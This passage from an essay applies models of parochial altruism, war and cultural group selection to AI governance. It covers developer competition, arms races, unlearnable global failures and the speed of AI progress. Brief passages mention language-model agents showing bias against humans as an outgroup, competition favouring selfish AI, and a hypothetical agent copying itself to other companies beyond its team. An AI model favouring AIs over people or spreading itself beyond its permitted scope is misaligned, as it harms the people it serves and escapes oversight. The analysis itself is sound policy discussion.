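*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates how loyalty within groups and hostility between them could have evolved together among early human foragers. The simulated population has 20 groups of 26 people, and a quarter of the people change groups each generation. Each person inherits two traits. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which their whole group shares. Parochial people are hostile to other groups and miss the gains from peaceful exchange, which are worth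 up to 0.026 to a tolerant person.

Each generation, every group meets another group. The meeting is more likely to turn hostile if either group has more parochial people. Only parochial altruists fight, because they are both hostile to outsiders and willing to risk death for their group. The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If half of one group and 30% of the other are fighters, that probability is 20%. A war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, half of the weaker group's survivors also die, and the winners' children replace them.

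Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Tolerant altruists give something up to provide a benefit that others share, and their generosity doesn't make their groups grow faster in peacetime because the model fixes group size. Parochial people who aren't altruists give up exchange and get nothing in return. Groups of parochial altruists win wars, even though each member has both disadvantages and would leave more children by switching type.

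The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful one, 4% are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike one, two-thirds are parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. The switch from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

Larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, which reduces both war deaths and the share of parochial altruists. This complicates the proposal, because the strong group boundaries that protected complement use in simulations could also preserve hostility between groups.

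Choi and Bowles don't claim that genes for these traits exist. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible, though a version in which people's preferences change through experience remains open. They tested parts of that version in five studies with 1,121 people. Among fans of two rival German football clubs, generosity towards one's own side and a preference for it over the other side each predicted who would pay to harm the rivals. But when American Democrats and Republicans could also help their own side without hurting the other, generous people without that preference tended to choose that option.

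Altruism and parochialism also didn't rise together, contrary to the model's prediction. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people living near hostile neighbours were more altruistic than those further away, but no more parochial. Americans were more parochial in conflicts they saw as intense, but no more altruistic. So loyalty can exist without hostility, and a designer can make hostility less likely by giving members a peaceful way to help their group.

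In a mixed group, the worst division would be between people and AI. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) examines bias against humans in language-model agents. It starts from a classic experiment in which people randomly assigned to meaningless groups often favour their own group when they divide resources between others. An overlay that constantly reminds agents that they are AI could accidentally create this division.

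### Does imitation avoid the harm?

Choi and Bowles deliberately left out another way for altruism to spread, in which more altruistic groups send out more emigrants, so their result applies to rivalry in which groups destroy each other. Selection through imitation or customer choice is gentler. A firm can copy a more successful firm's noon rule without either firm being destroyed, and its employees end up better off.

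Payoff-biased imitation makes individuals more likely to copy those who earn more than they do, however the difference arose. If the members of two firms each earn a payoff of 2, a member of the first who observes the second copies its behaviour with probability 0.5. If the second firm sabotages the first and cuts its members' payoff to 1, that probability rises to 0.73. Victims who know about the sabotage may refuse to imitate it, and most countries ban it, which is a large part of why competition between firms is less destructive than war.

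Harm to third parties is harder to prevent, because customers mainly notice price and quality. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, expect selection among companies to favour acquiring energy and resources even when this causes damage elsewhere. Countries, by contrast, have a reason to preserve the resources in their own territory. Among large companies, carbon emissions rise with revenue, so anyone who copies the most successful companies may emit more too. Waring and colleagues conclude that copying between groups does not solve the problem, since it also spread the technology for burning fossil fuels.

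AI developers compete mostly by attracting customers and copying each other's methods. A developer that skips a safety test can still gain customers immediately, while people who never bought its product bear much of the risk. States can also attack a rival's computers or supplies, and often no court can stop them. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* (Barrett and Armstrong, 2023) describes arms races from which neither side can withdraw alone without risking annihilation. If governments come to see AI mainly as a source of military power, competition between developers could become part of such a race. Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI would then apply more strongly.

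### Failures that leave nobody to learn

Selection between groups can remove a harmful norm only if some groups without it survive the harm.

Suppose a practice makes firms grow 5% faster per year but carries a 1% yearly chance of disaster. If disasters strike firms separately and 100 firms use the practice, about one fails each year and the others can find out why. If any disaster would strike every firm at once, there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without one. By then, firms with the practice will have grown to about 2.7 times the size of those without it. A disaster then destroys careful and careless firms alike, so being careful never becomes an advantage. In Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, people survived the shared failures and could restore the AI systems that had helped.

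History is also a poor guide to such risks. Anyone who can consult it lives in a world that has avoided extinction, whether because the risk was low or by luck.

According to Barrett and Armstrong, a behaviour only has to do better than the local alternatives to count as adaptive. Competition within a species can therefore, in principle, drive the species to extinction, even though each step benefits whoever takes it.

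Groups can still learn from a worldwide failure if it is survivable and affects them differently, because they can compare outcomes. An analysis of 57 countries cited by Wilson and colleagues found that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with loose social norms had five times the cases and eight times the deaths of countries with strict ones. Other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap.

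Widespread copying can leave groups with no one to learn from after a failure, even if nobody dies. If every firm copies the one that saved the most money by dismissing the staff who could work without AI, no firm will be able to show the others how to manage when the AI fails. People can try to foresee such failures through tests, simulations and near misses, but they then have to act before selection between groups favors doing so.

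### Only one world

Some problems require rules that everyone follows. For example, a limit on what AI developers may release does little against a worldwide danger if one capable developer ignores it. Selection between groups could shape such rules only if there were several world societies, some with better rules than others. There is only one, so the between-group term of the Price equation is zero at that level.

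Waring and his co-authors raise this objection about the environment, writing that "we have only one patch". They add that competition among countries and companies works against global rules, because those that exploit a shared resource gain on those that hold back. Zandee's simulated populations died out for the same reason when they all drew on one global stock. *Evolution and sustainability* calls this the "one planet problem" and describes it as controversial.

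The objection leaves room for global rules, but it implies that they must come from something other than selection between world societies, often against the pressure of selection between countries. Waring and his co-authors themselves mention the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Countries negotiated both treaties without competition from another world society.

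### Choosing the target on purpose

Wilson and colleagues reply that people can make the welfare of the whole planet the explicit target, try different ways of reaching it, and copy what works. They model this on how Toyota improves its factories. Workers report any problem on the assembly line, and the company tests solutions while watching their effects on the whole plant, since a change that speeds up one station may slow down another.

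*Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) describes policy as artificial selection that people use to avoid the worst effects of natural selection. After the world wars, governments created the League of Nations and then the United Nations to prevent more wars, with partial success. Richerson and colleagues write that competition between planets might also solve global problems, but only in science fiction, and the losers would suffer terribly.

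Whether this is still selection depends on what people are choosing between. If 50 cities try different rules for AI agents in public offices and others copy the best, there is variation, inheritance and selection, as in dog breeding. But the decision to judge the rules by everyone's welfare comes from argument and bargaining. So does any rule that works only if the whole world adopts it, because no city can test it alone. Wilson's reply therefore answers the objection by turning the most important part of the process into ordinary policy. Global rules for AI may still be a good idea, but human success with selection between groups gives little evidence that they will work.

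Policy also has to deal with unequal power. Richerson and his co-authors compare institutional change to a vote in which some people's votes count for more. In their example, polls suggest that most citizens support climate action, but the fossil fuel industry and its supporters can block all but gradual change. Powerful AI companies could influence the choice of target in the same way. Even without such pressure, people disagree about which norms are harmful.

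### The pace of selection and the pace of AI

A process that relies on groups failing may also be too slow. Waring and his co-authors put the typical lifetime of a nation at about 250 years and the average lifetime of a company at under 20. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

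| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| A norm spreads through a region of New Guinea by conquest and collapse | 500 to 1,000 years |
| Lifetime of a nation | about 250 years |
| Lifetime of a company | under 20 years |
| AI time horizons double, 2019–2025 | about 7 months |
| AI time horizons double, 2026 | about 3.6 months |

At the 2026 rate, a firm that tests a norm for a year would be judging it partly on agents that are out of date. Shorter trials would reveal fast effects, such as delays at a shared service, but would miss slow ones, such as employees losing their skills. Imitation is faster than waiting for firms to fail, but imitators also must wait for visible results.

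Faster progress also widens the gap between rivals. A developer six months ahead has a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as its rival's if horizons double every seven months, and about 3.2 times as long if they double every 3.6 months. In Choi and Bowles's model, groups go to war when they are unequal. States have many reasons for restraint that the model leaves out, but a lead that grows this quickly could tempt the stronger side to attack, or the weaker side to strike before it falls further behind.

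### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to let groups compete under common rules, as in the last of Ostrom's principles. Suppose a firm earns 3 per member by imposing a cost of 2 per member on outsiders, while a considerate firm earns 2. A member of the considerate firm who looks at the harmful firm copies it with probability 0.73. If a common rule makes the harmful firm pay for the damage, its payoff falls to 1 and the probability of copying it falls to 0.27. Industries can sometimes set up common rules themselves. *Evolution and sustainability* gives the example of SeaBOS, a coalition of some of the largest seafood companies that scientists helped to create. But voluntary coalitions have less influence over companies that don't join.

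Small, reversible trials guard against failures too large to learn from. A firm can try new instructions on one team, keep the old ones so it can restore them, and leave other teams unchanged for comparison. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop the trial. But a trial on one team isn't small if it can cause widespread harm. An agent that can copy itself to other companies could spread a problem far beyond that team, and restoring the old instructions wouldn't remove the copies.

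Competitions can also reward groups for their effects on outsiders. Teams that share the data service could compete to reduce the waiting time of all its customers, so that crowding out another firm would lower their score. But any score is only a proxy for the real goal. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes how competition can pull a system towards the proxy, although people who care about the goal can pull it back. Barrett and Armstrong cite carbon offset programmes that issued credits for projects that didn't reduce emissions. Judges of an AI competition could make such failures less likely by asking outsiders how they had fared and by checking some effects that the competitors didn't know would count.
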